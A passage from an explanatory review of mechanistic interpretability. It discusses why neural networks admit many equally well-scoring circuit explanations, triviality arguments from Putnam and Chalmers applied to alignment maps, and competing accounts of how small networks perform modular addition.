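Many of these explanations are nearly the same. For another XOR network, the researchers published the full results of the algorithm-first search, which accepted four of 56 formulas. "Only A or only B" is not one of the four, so the test does reject some real alternatives. "One but not both" is, and so is this one:

not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

This is "one but not both" with its labels reversed. A neuron that stands for "not both" in one formula stands for "both" in the other, and the same goes for "at least one" and "neither". The remaining two formulas also differ from each other only in having their labels reversed. They compute XOR the same way as the first two, then check again that at least one input is on, which can't change the answer. Apart from that extra check, all four formulas describe the same method.

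The method's location in the network is less certain. "One but not both" has two mappings, which put "A or B" in different first-layer neurons. Both have an IIA of 100%, so patching either neuron can change the answer. Each mapping therefore leaves out a neuron that matters. Causal scrubbing would reject both mappings, because it also overwrites the parts that should be irrelevant under the theory.

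In the same network, the circuit-first search found 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. The researchers listed all 24 interpretations of one circuit, whose first layer has two neurons, here called P and Q. In twelve of them, P means "not both" and Q means "neither", and in the other twelve the meanings are swapped. Both readings fit each neuron because its activation is high when no input is on, medium when one is, and low when both are. A threshold between low and medium gives "not both", and a threshold between medium and high gives "neither". A more accurate description would be that both neurons track how many inputs are on, but the search only considers yes-or-no gates.

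A single patch would refute one of the two readings. Suppose neither input is on, and we replace P's activation with the one from a run where one input is on. If P means "not both", its value is still yes, and the network's output should still be no. If P means "neither", its value changes to no, and the output should change to yes. The circuit-first search accepts both readings because it doesn't run such patches.

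The two groups of twelve also contain near-duplicates. Each group has only three ways of setting the thresholds in the next layer, and each of these appears with four sets of gates. The four sets differ only in how they handle combinations that no input produces, such as "both inputs are on" together with "neither is on". So the 24 interpretations amount to six different claims about the neurons' values on real inputs. The totals clearly overstate how much the interpretations disagree, although this circuit has unusually few interpretations and larger circuits may have more that really differ.

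### Choosing the simplest explanation

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Choosing the simplest would eliminate the redundant check in the XOR formulas, but it wouldn't settle which of the two readings of P and Q is right, because both use the same gates and the same number of neurons. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also questions whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

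The same difficulty appears in language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits in GPT-2 for the two-names task that Makelov and colleagues used. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. This gave them two circuits, A with 1,158 connections and B with 1,289, out of more than 32,000 in the model. The circuits share only 96 connections, and each gets every answer right with all other connections set to zero. A rule that favours the sparsest circuit would choose A because it has 131 fewer connections. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with only three connections, but it isn't essential either, because they could remove any one of the three and still find other good circuits. They prove that, under mild assumptions, large networks will have several circuits with little overlap for the same task.

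It is less clear that GPT-2 normally uses both A and B. When Chen and colleagues removed A and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though B was intact except for the 96 connections it shares with A. Either B depends on those 96 connections, or it works only when the rest of the model is switched off, which never happens in normal use.

### From toy networks to large models

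The Grenoble researchers tried to show that the problem persists in larger networks. They trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Each of these, joined to the complete earlier layers, is a valid circuit for the whole network. But the layers they searched are only three neurons wide, about the size of the XOR network, so the result is weak evidence about larger networks. A large language model has far more neurons than an XOR network but also performs far more tasks, and in the toy experiments these two factors had opposite effects on the number of explanations.

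Two studies from 2026 tested language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters questions that take two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its hero Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the final one, such as "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing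 line between less and more confident after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence needs a new test.

Different circuits don't always mean different computations, though. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model repeats an earlier sequence, varying only how common the tokens were. Rare tokens led to larger circuits, which looked like specialisation, but connections found for only one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most ranges were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two rules that used different components, and the same procedure detected the difference.

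### When analysts choose different settings

The circuit a researcher finds also depends on the search settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined what this would mean for the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small on the two-names task, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published tools. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

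A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers perform the computation and how many components take part. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement was that many components in the early layers perform the computation, and the next most common was that a few components in the late layers do. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored the number of components, the layers still differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits.

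Mahale argues that these circuits get different examples right, so they are not interchangeable in the way Makou and colleagues describe. But many of them barely perform the task. A third have only ten connections, and circuits that small pick the right name about half the time. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement. The study shows how much an undocumented choice of settings can change a report, but not that GPT-2 has thousands of equally good explanations. It also covers only one model and one task.

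### Is prediction and control enough?

On a pragmatic view, a network can have several acceptable explanations, because an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network, and several may do that equally well. Physicists have long used both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities and make identical predictions. Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on these grounds when Makelov and colleagues argued that it produced illusions.

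Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue instead that a network contains a single underlying explanation, which researchers should try to extract. A proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. By this standard, the claim that P and Q track the number of active inputs is better than either yes-or-no reading, because it accounts for all three levels. A complete list of the activations would match even better but teach researchers nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want explanations to compress what they explain, which brings back the problem of how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

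Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a middle way. They accept that evidence may narrow the candidates down to a group rather than to a single explanation. What matters is whether the members of the group agree on the question that someone wants to answer. They object to the purely pragmatic view because a method may succeed in a test for reasons that no longer hold in actual use. Success in the test is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass there and fail later. They distinguish three kinds of evidence, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example:

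| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation: activations predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: replacing activations changes how often the model refuses | The replacement has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will stop new attacks |
| Counterfactual: on one particular prompt, a certain change would have led to refusal | The claim about that prompt | The same claim about other prompts |

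Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret about half of the claims more strongly than the evidence supported. This estimate is rough because it depends on verbs such as "encodes", which researchers often use loosely.

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions under which its results would identify a mechanism. For a high IIA, one such assumption is that the search found a real alignment and not an artefact of its own training. Five papers treated a good score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, three did so with caveats, and two, both critiques of existing methods, kept them separate. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. They report that a larger audit of 30 papers also found no sections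 on assumptions, but its coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which would rarely reveal one.

### Stricter tests

If several theories pass a test, a researcher can look for a new intervention for which they predict different results. Khanzadeh and colleagues' procedure repeatedly picks such an intervention, runs it and discards the theories that predicted the wrong result. It stops when the remaining theories agree on every intervention within a set limit. For the classifiers that might use either the shape or the hue of a digit, the procedure took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

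The guarantee holds only if the correct theory is on the list. For example, the list might include both yes-or-no readings of P and Q but omit the one in which they track a number. Khanzadeh and colleagues found that when a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the procedure could certify a false conclusion without warning. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these errors.

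Several of the Grenoble researchers have since worked on a better score. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty measures on ten systems with known explanations, including a simulated gas and a simulated processor. They also built six small models and planted an error in the explanation of each. IIA caught two of the six errors.

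Their own measure, causal abstraction error, detected all six. It intervenes on several variables at once. Unlike IIA, it can compare intermediate values as well as outputs, and it adds noise to the parts that the theory leaves out as irrelevant, so it should also detect the XOR mappings that leave out an active neuron. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, but finding an error that occurs on only one input in a thousand takes thousands of interventions. Only two of the ten systems had parts that the theory left out, so most of the evidence for adding noise to such parts comes from the small models.

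Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure only evaluates a given theory together with a given map from activations to variables. It doesn't limit how complicated the map can be, so a false theory can pass if the map is complicated enough. A theorem from 2025 shows how far this can go when the map is unrestricted.

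## Random networks that pass an intervention test

Philosophers encountered the problem of unrestricted maps long before interpretability researchers did. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. In 1992, according to the philosopher Shagrir, John Searle argued that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. These arguments threaten the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right program, because a rock that runs every program would then have a mind.

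### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

Putnam's construction takes three steps:

1. Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and divide the time into seven one-minute intervals. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because signals from its surroundings keep changing it. Each interval therefore has its own set of physical states, s1 to s7.
2. Choose an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. In seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
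3. Let A stand for "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B for "s2, s4 or s6".

Under this map the rock goes through ABABABA as well, and a different map would give any other sequence.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that the map covers only what the rock did. To implement the automaton, the rock must go to B whenever it is in A, however it got there. Putnam's rock might have done something else if conditions around it had been slightly different at 12:03. An automaton may also have rules for states that never come up in a particular run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those rules. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers by making a weaker claim than Putnam's, limited to the sequence of states that an automaton actually goes through in a finite time.

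Counterfactuals turn out not to be enough. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives with a machine that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. Suppose the simple machine also keeps a record of all its inputs. Each possible record can then stand for the state that the prime-testing machine would have reached after those inputs. With this map, the simple machine makes the right transition for every input it could receive, so it counts as testing for primes. (Chalmers also gives it a dial with many settings, to represent any states that the inputs never lead to.)

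Chalmers found this result counterintuitive and concluded that the states of an automaton need parts. In his revised account, each part of the automaton's state corresponds to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another according to the automaton's rules for every combination of values. Very few physical systems would meet this condition for a complex automaton. Constructive abstraction places much the same condition on a neural network by requiring a separate group of units for each variable.

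### A theorem about almost every network

A group at ETH Zürich and EPFL proved that the demand becomes trivial if researchers may re-express the units freely. The theorem, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, is about alignment maps. An alignment map is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, so that each variable of an algorithm can have its own coordinates. In distributed alignment search, the alignment map is a rotation. The theorem allows any invertible function, and it makes five assumptions:

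- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and for digital images.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activations in that layer lead to that output.
- The network is big enough. Each variable of the algorithm gets one coordinate, in an order that fits the order of the layers, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
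- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has an alignment map that gives it an IIA of 100%. This holds for patches on several variables at once, as long as the patched values come from runs of the network.

Most of the assumptions are realistic. The researchers prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding. They also compared a small trained network's activations for 1.28 million inputs and found no two the same. The assumption about outputs can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though earlier work suggests this is rare in practice.

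To see how the proof works, suppose a network computes XOR and has a hidden layer with two units. The first unit, h1, has a different value, from 1 to 4, for each of the four possible inputs. The second, h2, is the XOR of the inputs, and the output copies it.

| Input (A, B) | h1 | h2 | Output | New coordinates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | (2, 2) |
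| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 | (4, 4) |

We test a false theory, that this layer stores A in a variable and that a later step combines it with B. If we place the variable in h1, patches never change the output, and the theory is right on only 8 of the 16 patches. The alignment map from the proof makes it right on all of them:

1. The map gives each input new coordinates, either of which is enough to identify the input. The variable for A gets the first coordinate, and the second is the spare one.
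2. The base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1). Patching the first coordinate gives (4, 1).
3. No input has the coordinates (4, 1), so we may choose which activations they correspond to. The first coordinate comes from an input with A = 1, and the second from an input with B = 0. The theory therefore predicts the output 1.
4. We choose h1 = 41 and h2 = 1. No input produces these activations, so they are free to use, and the network turns them into the output 1.

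The same recipe works for all 12 mixed pairs of coordinates. The theory now has perfect IIA, although nothing after the hidden layer uses A. We combine A with B in the alignment map, when we choose activations that lead to the right answer.

The full proof repeats this step for each layer. There are always unused activations left, because the inputs and patches produce only countably many activation vectors, while uncountably many vectors lead to each output. The assumption that no layer loses information corresponds to the record of inputs in Chalmers's simple machine.

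Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality argument, one that plausibly applies to every earlier causal account of implementation. One possible defence of Chalmers's account is that it requires the parts to occupy separate regions, whereas a coordinate in the proof may depend on every unit in the layer. But if each region has to be a group of units, this requirement also excludes the rotations used in distributed alignment search.

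### Learning the maps

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. The Swiss researchers compare that map to extreme overfitting because it depends on complete information about the network and its activations. They therefore tested whether a computer could learn such maps from examples and apply them to new examples. Their non-linear maps were neural networks in which every step has an inverse.

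The researchers began with the hierarchical equality task and networks with three layers of 16 units. They trained each map on 1.28 million patches and computed the IIA on 10,000 others. With rotations, the theories that use one or both equalities scored much lower in the third layer, as in the original experiment. With non-linear maps of ten layers, these theories scored close to 100% in every layer. The drop in later layers had seemed to show where the network merges the two relations, but it disappeared with the more flexible maps. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

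For the theory that the network stores the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. This was the only theory whose maps were strikingly hard to learn, although Geiger and colleagues take the experiments to show that the maps are hard to learn in general. The theorem guarantees that a map exists for this theory too, so the researchers who ran the experiments looked into why they couldn't find one. With only 1,000 training patches, the map reached over 99% on those patches, which suggests that it memorised them. With the full 1.28 million, it didn't get above 55% even on its training data. The trained network still barely distinguishes the objects. In the third layer, the smallest distance between inputs with different equalities was about 45 times the smallest distance between inputs with the same equalities, compared with about twice in the raw inputs.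 A map for the first object has to separate these nearly identical activations, and the researchers think theirs was too small to do so.

Another experiment used two networks, each trained to implement a different known algorithm in its second layer. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the first two pairs both match or the last two both match. One algorithm checks these two conditions and answers yes if either holds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one of the outer pairs does, and answers yes if both conditions hold. The two algorithms always give the same answer. With linear maps, the right algorithm had an IIA of about 100% in that layer, while the wrong one had about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, the difference nearly vanished in the first network, and both algorithms reached 100% in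 the second. This is the clearest evidence that a high IIA with a flexible map does little to identify the network's algorithm, because we know which theory is false.

### Two names and a random language model

The researchers then turned to language models and indirect object identification, the task in which a sentence names two people. If a text says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and continues with "Kristi gave it to", the correct next word is "Juana", the indirect object. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was mentioned first or second, and it answers with the other person's name.

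The four models were from the Pythia family and had 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger ones learned the task. With non-linear maps, the algorithm still had a perfect IIA on all four models when their weights were random. It scored lower on the two small models after training, perhaps because their activations had become too similar for the map to tell them apart. The researchers also tracked the scores through training for the largest model, which started to get the answers right around step 3,000.

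| Alignment map | IIA during the training of the largest model |
| --- | --- |
| Non-linear, 8 layers | close to 100% at every stage, including with random weights |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | similar, with a dip around step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | reaches 100% later in training |
| Linear | close to 100% only in the fully trained model |

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the results on random models. The proof needs this assumption for runs without a patch, where the alignment map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its own answer, right or wrong. When base and source differ, the patch creates a new combination of coordinates, which the map can send to activations that lead to the right answer. IIA measured only on such patches can therefore be perfect even if the network's own answers are no better than chance.

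The map had not simply memorised sentences, since the test sentences were new, but the names in them also appeared in the training sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they found no map that worked on the random model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100% and linear maps scored fairly high. Testing on new names separated a model that had learned the task from one that had not, although the researchers ran this check on only one layer of the largest model.

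But testing on new inputs doesn't always expose a false theory. In the tasks with pairs, the objects are random vectors, so practically every object in the test patches was new to the map. With non-linear maps, scores still exceeded 80% on random networks, and the wrong algorithm still scored nearly perfectly on networks trained to implement the other algorithm.

### Implementation without explanation

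Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept the theorem's conclusion that nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm, but deny that this explains much.

Their example is M*, the rival algorithm for hierarchical equality in which D1 is idle and D2 holds the final answer. We can translate the states of M* into states of M:

- B1 = D1
- B2 = 1 if D1 and D2 are equal, and 0 if they differ

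The translation is invertible, since D2 is 1 exactly when B1 and B2 are equal. With the base (1, 1, 1, 1) and the source (1, 0, 1, 0) from before, M* starts with D1 = 1 and D2 = 1, which translates to B1 = 1 and B2 = 1. Patching in the source's value of B1, which is 0, gives B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, which translates back to D1 = 0 and D2 = 0. The answer changes from yes to no, as M predicts. Copying only D1 from the source would not change the answer.

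The patch works because translating back recomputes D2, the variable that holds the answer. In terms of M*, setting B1 to 0 fixes D1 at 0 and gives D2 a new mechanism, which ignores the first pair and outputs 1 if the second pair differs. Geiger and colleagues accept this as a legitimate intervention. It lets us control M* in the terms of M, and we can still change one variable of M while leaving the others as they were. They find it hard to see what more we could demand if we only wanted to explain one fixed behaviour of one system at one time.

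But we usually want to predict what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after further training. Suppose a child solves the equality task with one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. If the child uses M and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we would expect the child to manage a version with arrows in place of faces, because only the comparison that sets B2 has to handle a new kind of object. The translation from M* to M gives us no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an algorithm explains behaviour only if the system's own mechanism applies that algorithm to new inputs. As an example of useful prediction, they cite Huang and colleagues, who used variables located in a model to predict its errors on unfamiliar prompts.

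This reply preserves the definition of implementation but makes it much less interesting. On this view, saying that a network implements an algorithm tells us only what we could have worked out from its size and outputs, and the question researchers care about is which implementations explain the network's behavior. Prediction is a reasonable test of explanation, and the random language model failed one version of that test when the names were new. But Huang and colleagues searched only with linear maps. Nobody in these studies checked whether a non-linear map for a false algorithm would also predict errors on unfamiliar prompts.

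### What each restriction costs

The alternative is to keep a strong notion of implementation and allow fewer maps. A restriction to linear maps would rule out M* as an implementation of M. To see why, consider two patches on the layer that holds D1 and D2:

| Base (D1, D2) | Source (D1, D2) | Change that M predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | yes to no |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | no to yes |

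In both rows, D1 falls by 1 from base to source and D2 stays the same. Any linear coordinate therefore changes by the same amount in both rows, and patching it shifts D2 by the same amount in both. But D2 would have to fall in the first row and rise in the second, so no linear map works.

However, a linear search can miss variables that a network uses. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, which store a symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. They knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, but researchers who mostly search with linear maps would be slow to find one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* adds that results from a method that assumes linear storage cannot be evidence for it. The paper leans towards linear maps for the task with two names,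 because the linear scores followed the model's own accuracy most closely, but it acknowledges that it cannot justify this formally. The linear IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may perform part of the task itself.

A compromise is to allow non-linear maps but penalise complicated ones. Researchers had the same debate about probes. Since a network's activations may preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe can compute almost any quantity from them, whether or not the network does. A weak probe avoids this but misses information stored in a complicated form. The Swiss researchers list several proposals from that debate. Hewitt and Liang (2019) controlled for how much a probe can memorise, an approach that others have since applied to causal abstraction. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) reported the trade-off between accuracy and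 complexity, and Voita and Titov (2020) scored probes by description length, which penalises complexity. None of these settled how complex a probe may be. For alignment maps, too, a curve of IIA against complexity is more informative than one score, as the table for the largest Pythia model shows. The researcher still has to decide at what point on the curve the map, rather than the network, is doing the computation.

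Some philosophers would allow only natural ways of dividing a system into states. This restriction excludes Putnam's state "s1, s3, s5 or s7", but Chalmers had already rejected it because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states. The individual units of a neural network are obvious candidates for natural parts, but requiring each variable to have its own units would bring back the problem that trained networks spread a variable over many units.

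Others require grounds for saying what a state represents that don't depend on its place in the proposed algorithm. We have such grounds for inputs and outputs, since we know which objects a network receives and what its answers mean, but they are harder to find for the steps in between. Geiger and colleagues hold that a state represents something if the state carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. To check whether the system uses the information, we have to know which states cause what, and that depends on how we divided the system into variables.

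*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, October 2026) suggests a restriction on where a map may mix activations. It starts with coordinates already divided into blocks, one for each variable of an algorithm. Invertible changes within a block, however non-linear, preserve every constructive abstraction on those blocks, as do rearrangements of the coordinates that keep track of which block each one belongs to. Every other change of coordinates breaks at least one abstraction. One counterexample replaces the first of two binary variables with the XOR of both. Setting the original variable to 0 then means copying one new variable into the other instead of fixing a variable at a constant. Apart from the labels, this is the translation that turned M* into M.

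The theorem's construction would fail if researchers fixed the blocks in advance and allowed the map to re-express values only within each block. A patch replaces a whole block with its values from the source, so re-expressing the block internally doesn't change the result. A variable could then have a non-linear form without letting the map compute the answer.

But Zaghw and colleagues assume the blocks and the abstraction, and they don't show how to find either in a trained network. In their experiment, they separately trained ten small networks on artificial data with two known factors, then fitted maps between the blocks of the four networks that reconstructed the data well. Edits to a factor carried over between these networks with little error. In a language model, researchers would first have to re-express a layer to find its blocks, which again raises the question of which maps to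 allow. The rule is also stricter than necessary for some algorithms. Suppose a block contains two binary values and the algorithm uses only whether they differ. Flipping both whenever a value in another block is 1 mixes the two blocks but leaves the algorithm's variable unchanged.

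## Modular addition: one algorithm or two?

If a network is small enough, researchers can try to work out its algorithm from the weights instead of searching for an alignment map. The best-known case is modular addition. Addition modulo n gives the remainder after dividing the sum by n. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, and 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

Small networks trained on modular addition usually represent the numbers as points on circles. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, attribute this to the penalty on large weights during training, which favours an arrangement that needs only two dimensions. Researchers disagree about how the networks then combine two numbers, and about whether networks that seem to do it differently use different algorithms.

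### The Fourier account

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer on addition modulo 113. The transformer had one attention layer, which combined information about the two numbers, and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised those pairs but failed on the rest, and it learned to add nearly all the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

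According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network adds a and b in four steps:

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores cos(wa) and sin(wa). The whole number k is the frequency, and each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn.
2. It finds the point for a + b with two trigonometric identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
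3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 when c is right.
4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores. The total for an answer is its logit, and the highest logit wins.

The network needs no separate step to take the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the same point. It needs several frequencies because a single wave gives some wrong answers nearly the same score as the right one. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the answer that is eight too high scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. When all five waves are added with equal weight, that wrong answer totals 1.4 and the right answer totals 5.

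The weights fit this account closely. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduce the map from the MLP neurons to the logits with an error below 0.55%. Along these directions, the neurons' activations match cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. The sum of the five waves explains 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits. Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and measured its loss, a measure of error that started at 0.00000024:

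| Change | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas that each use one frequency | rises by 3% |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | falls by 50% |
| Remove the ten directions | rises to 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73. The account also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much the network relied on the five frequencies during training and found that the mechanism formed gradually before accuracy on new pairs jumped. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still presented trigonometric addition as the recovered algorithm.

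This is strong evidence that points on circles go into the computation and functions of a + b come out. It is weaker evidence for the multiplication in the second step. The formulas for the 433 neurons contain products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb), but they describe the neurons after the ReLU, which can create such terms even if the network multiplied nothing beforehand. Squaring cos(wa) + cos(wb) gives a term containing the product of the two cosines, and the bend in a ReLU has a similar effect.

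### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked what happens when a network can't multiply in its attention layer. Attention normally can, because its weights depend on the input. They trained one network with ordinary attention and another with fixed attention weights, which can only add the two points. Both learned addition modulo 59. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first network uses the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues, which they named the Clock, while the second uses a new one, the Pizza. For one frequency, the logits are:

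- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

One example is 10 + 3 on an ordinary clock face, with angles measured from 12. Ten is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.50, −0.87), and three is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1).

The Clock multiplies the two inputs' coordinates to get a new point. Its first coordinate is 0.50·0 − (−0.87)·1 = 0.87, and its second is −0.87·0 + 0.50·1 = 0.50. The point is at 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

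The Pizza averages:

1. The midpoint of the two points is (0.25, 0.07), at 15 degrees. This is half the angle of the right answer.
2. To double the angle without multiplying, the Pizza uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The new first coordinate is 0.25 − 0.07 = 0.18.
3. The second coordinate comes from the same subtraction with the axes turned by 45 degrees: |0.25 + 0.07|/√2 − |0.25 − 0.07|/√2 ≈ 0.09.
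4. The result, (0.18, 0.09), is at about 27 degrees. The nearest hour is 1.

A ReLU network can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The algorithm is called Pizza because the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines divide the disc like slices of a pizza.

The extra factor in the Pizza's formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, here 0.26. It makes the Pizza unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their answers are 8 and 10. Using several circles reduces the problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, while the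 Clock network with three circles was still 100% accurate.

They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart:

- Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to a small change in the point for a and in the point for b. A network that only adds the points responds in the same way to both. In the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on the other.
- Distance irrelevance takes the right answer's logit and asks how much it still varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. The score is low for the Pizza, because its extra factor depends on a − b.

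| Measure | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles in the Pizza network. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the resulting logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. They then trained many networks with different mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the learned algorithm changed from Pizza to Clock, and in wider networks this change occurred at a higher share. They also found a Pizza in a sufficiently wide network with fully ordinary attention. These results concern only networks with circular embeddings, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained.

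Neither measure detects the multiplication directly. Symmetric gradients rule out the Clock, but asymmetric gradients could have causes other than the Clock. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza by its output pattern rather than its circuit, so two networks with different circuits may both count as Pizzas.

### One template for many networks

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a single description for all these networks, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

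The Chinese Remainder Theorem requires a modulus that splits into coprime factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13, but 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar anyway. At each frequency, active neurons narrow the answer down to numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Different frequencies put different numbers next to each other, so the groups overlap at the right answer. They call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

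The proposed algorithm needs few frequencies. Under a proven bound, four random frequencies are enough for modulus n = 59 to give at least an even chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by a tenth of its own value. The number needed rises by about two for each tenfold increase in n. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew with the logarithm of n, both in transformers with either kind of attention and in networks without attention. For n = 66, where exact remainder groups exist, all types of network favoured the frequencies that match those groups.

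The description rests on what McCracken and colleagues call simple neurons. Before the ReLU, a simple neuron of frequency f computes

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), with w = 2πf/n

The phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b excite the neuron most. McCracken and colleagues trained networks of one to four layers under many settings. Simple neurons fitted the first layer well in all the architectures, and replacing the real neurons with the fitted formulas usually left accuracy unchanged. Fitting deeper layers of transformers also required terms in a + b. The fits don't contradict the products that Nanda and colleagues found, because those products describe neurons after the ReLU.

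At this stage, McCracken and colleagues did not deny that the Clock and the Pizza were different circuits. They called their account an abstract algorithm that could be implemented in different ways, just as a graph search can use either a queue or a linked list. They also conjectured that the account extends to other groups, mathematical structures that include the ways of reordering a list.

### A disc in both networks

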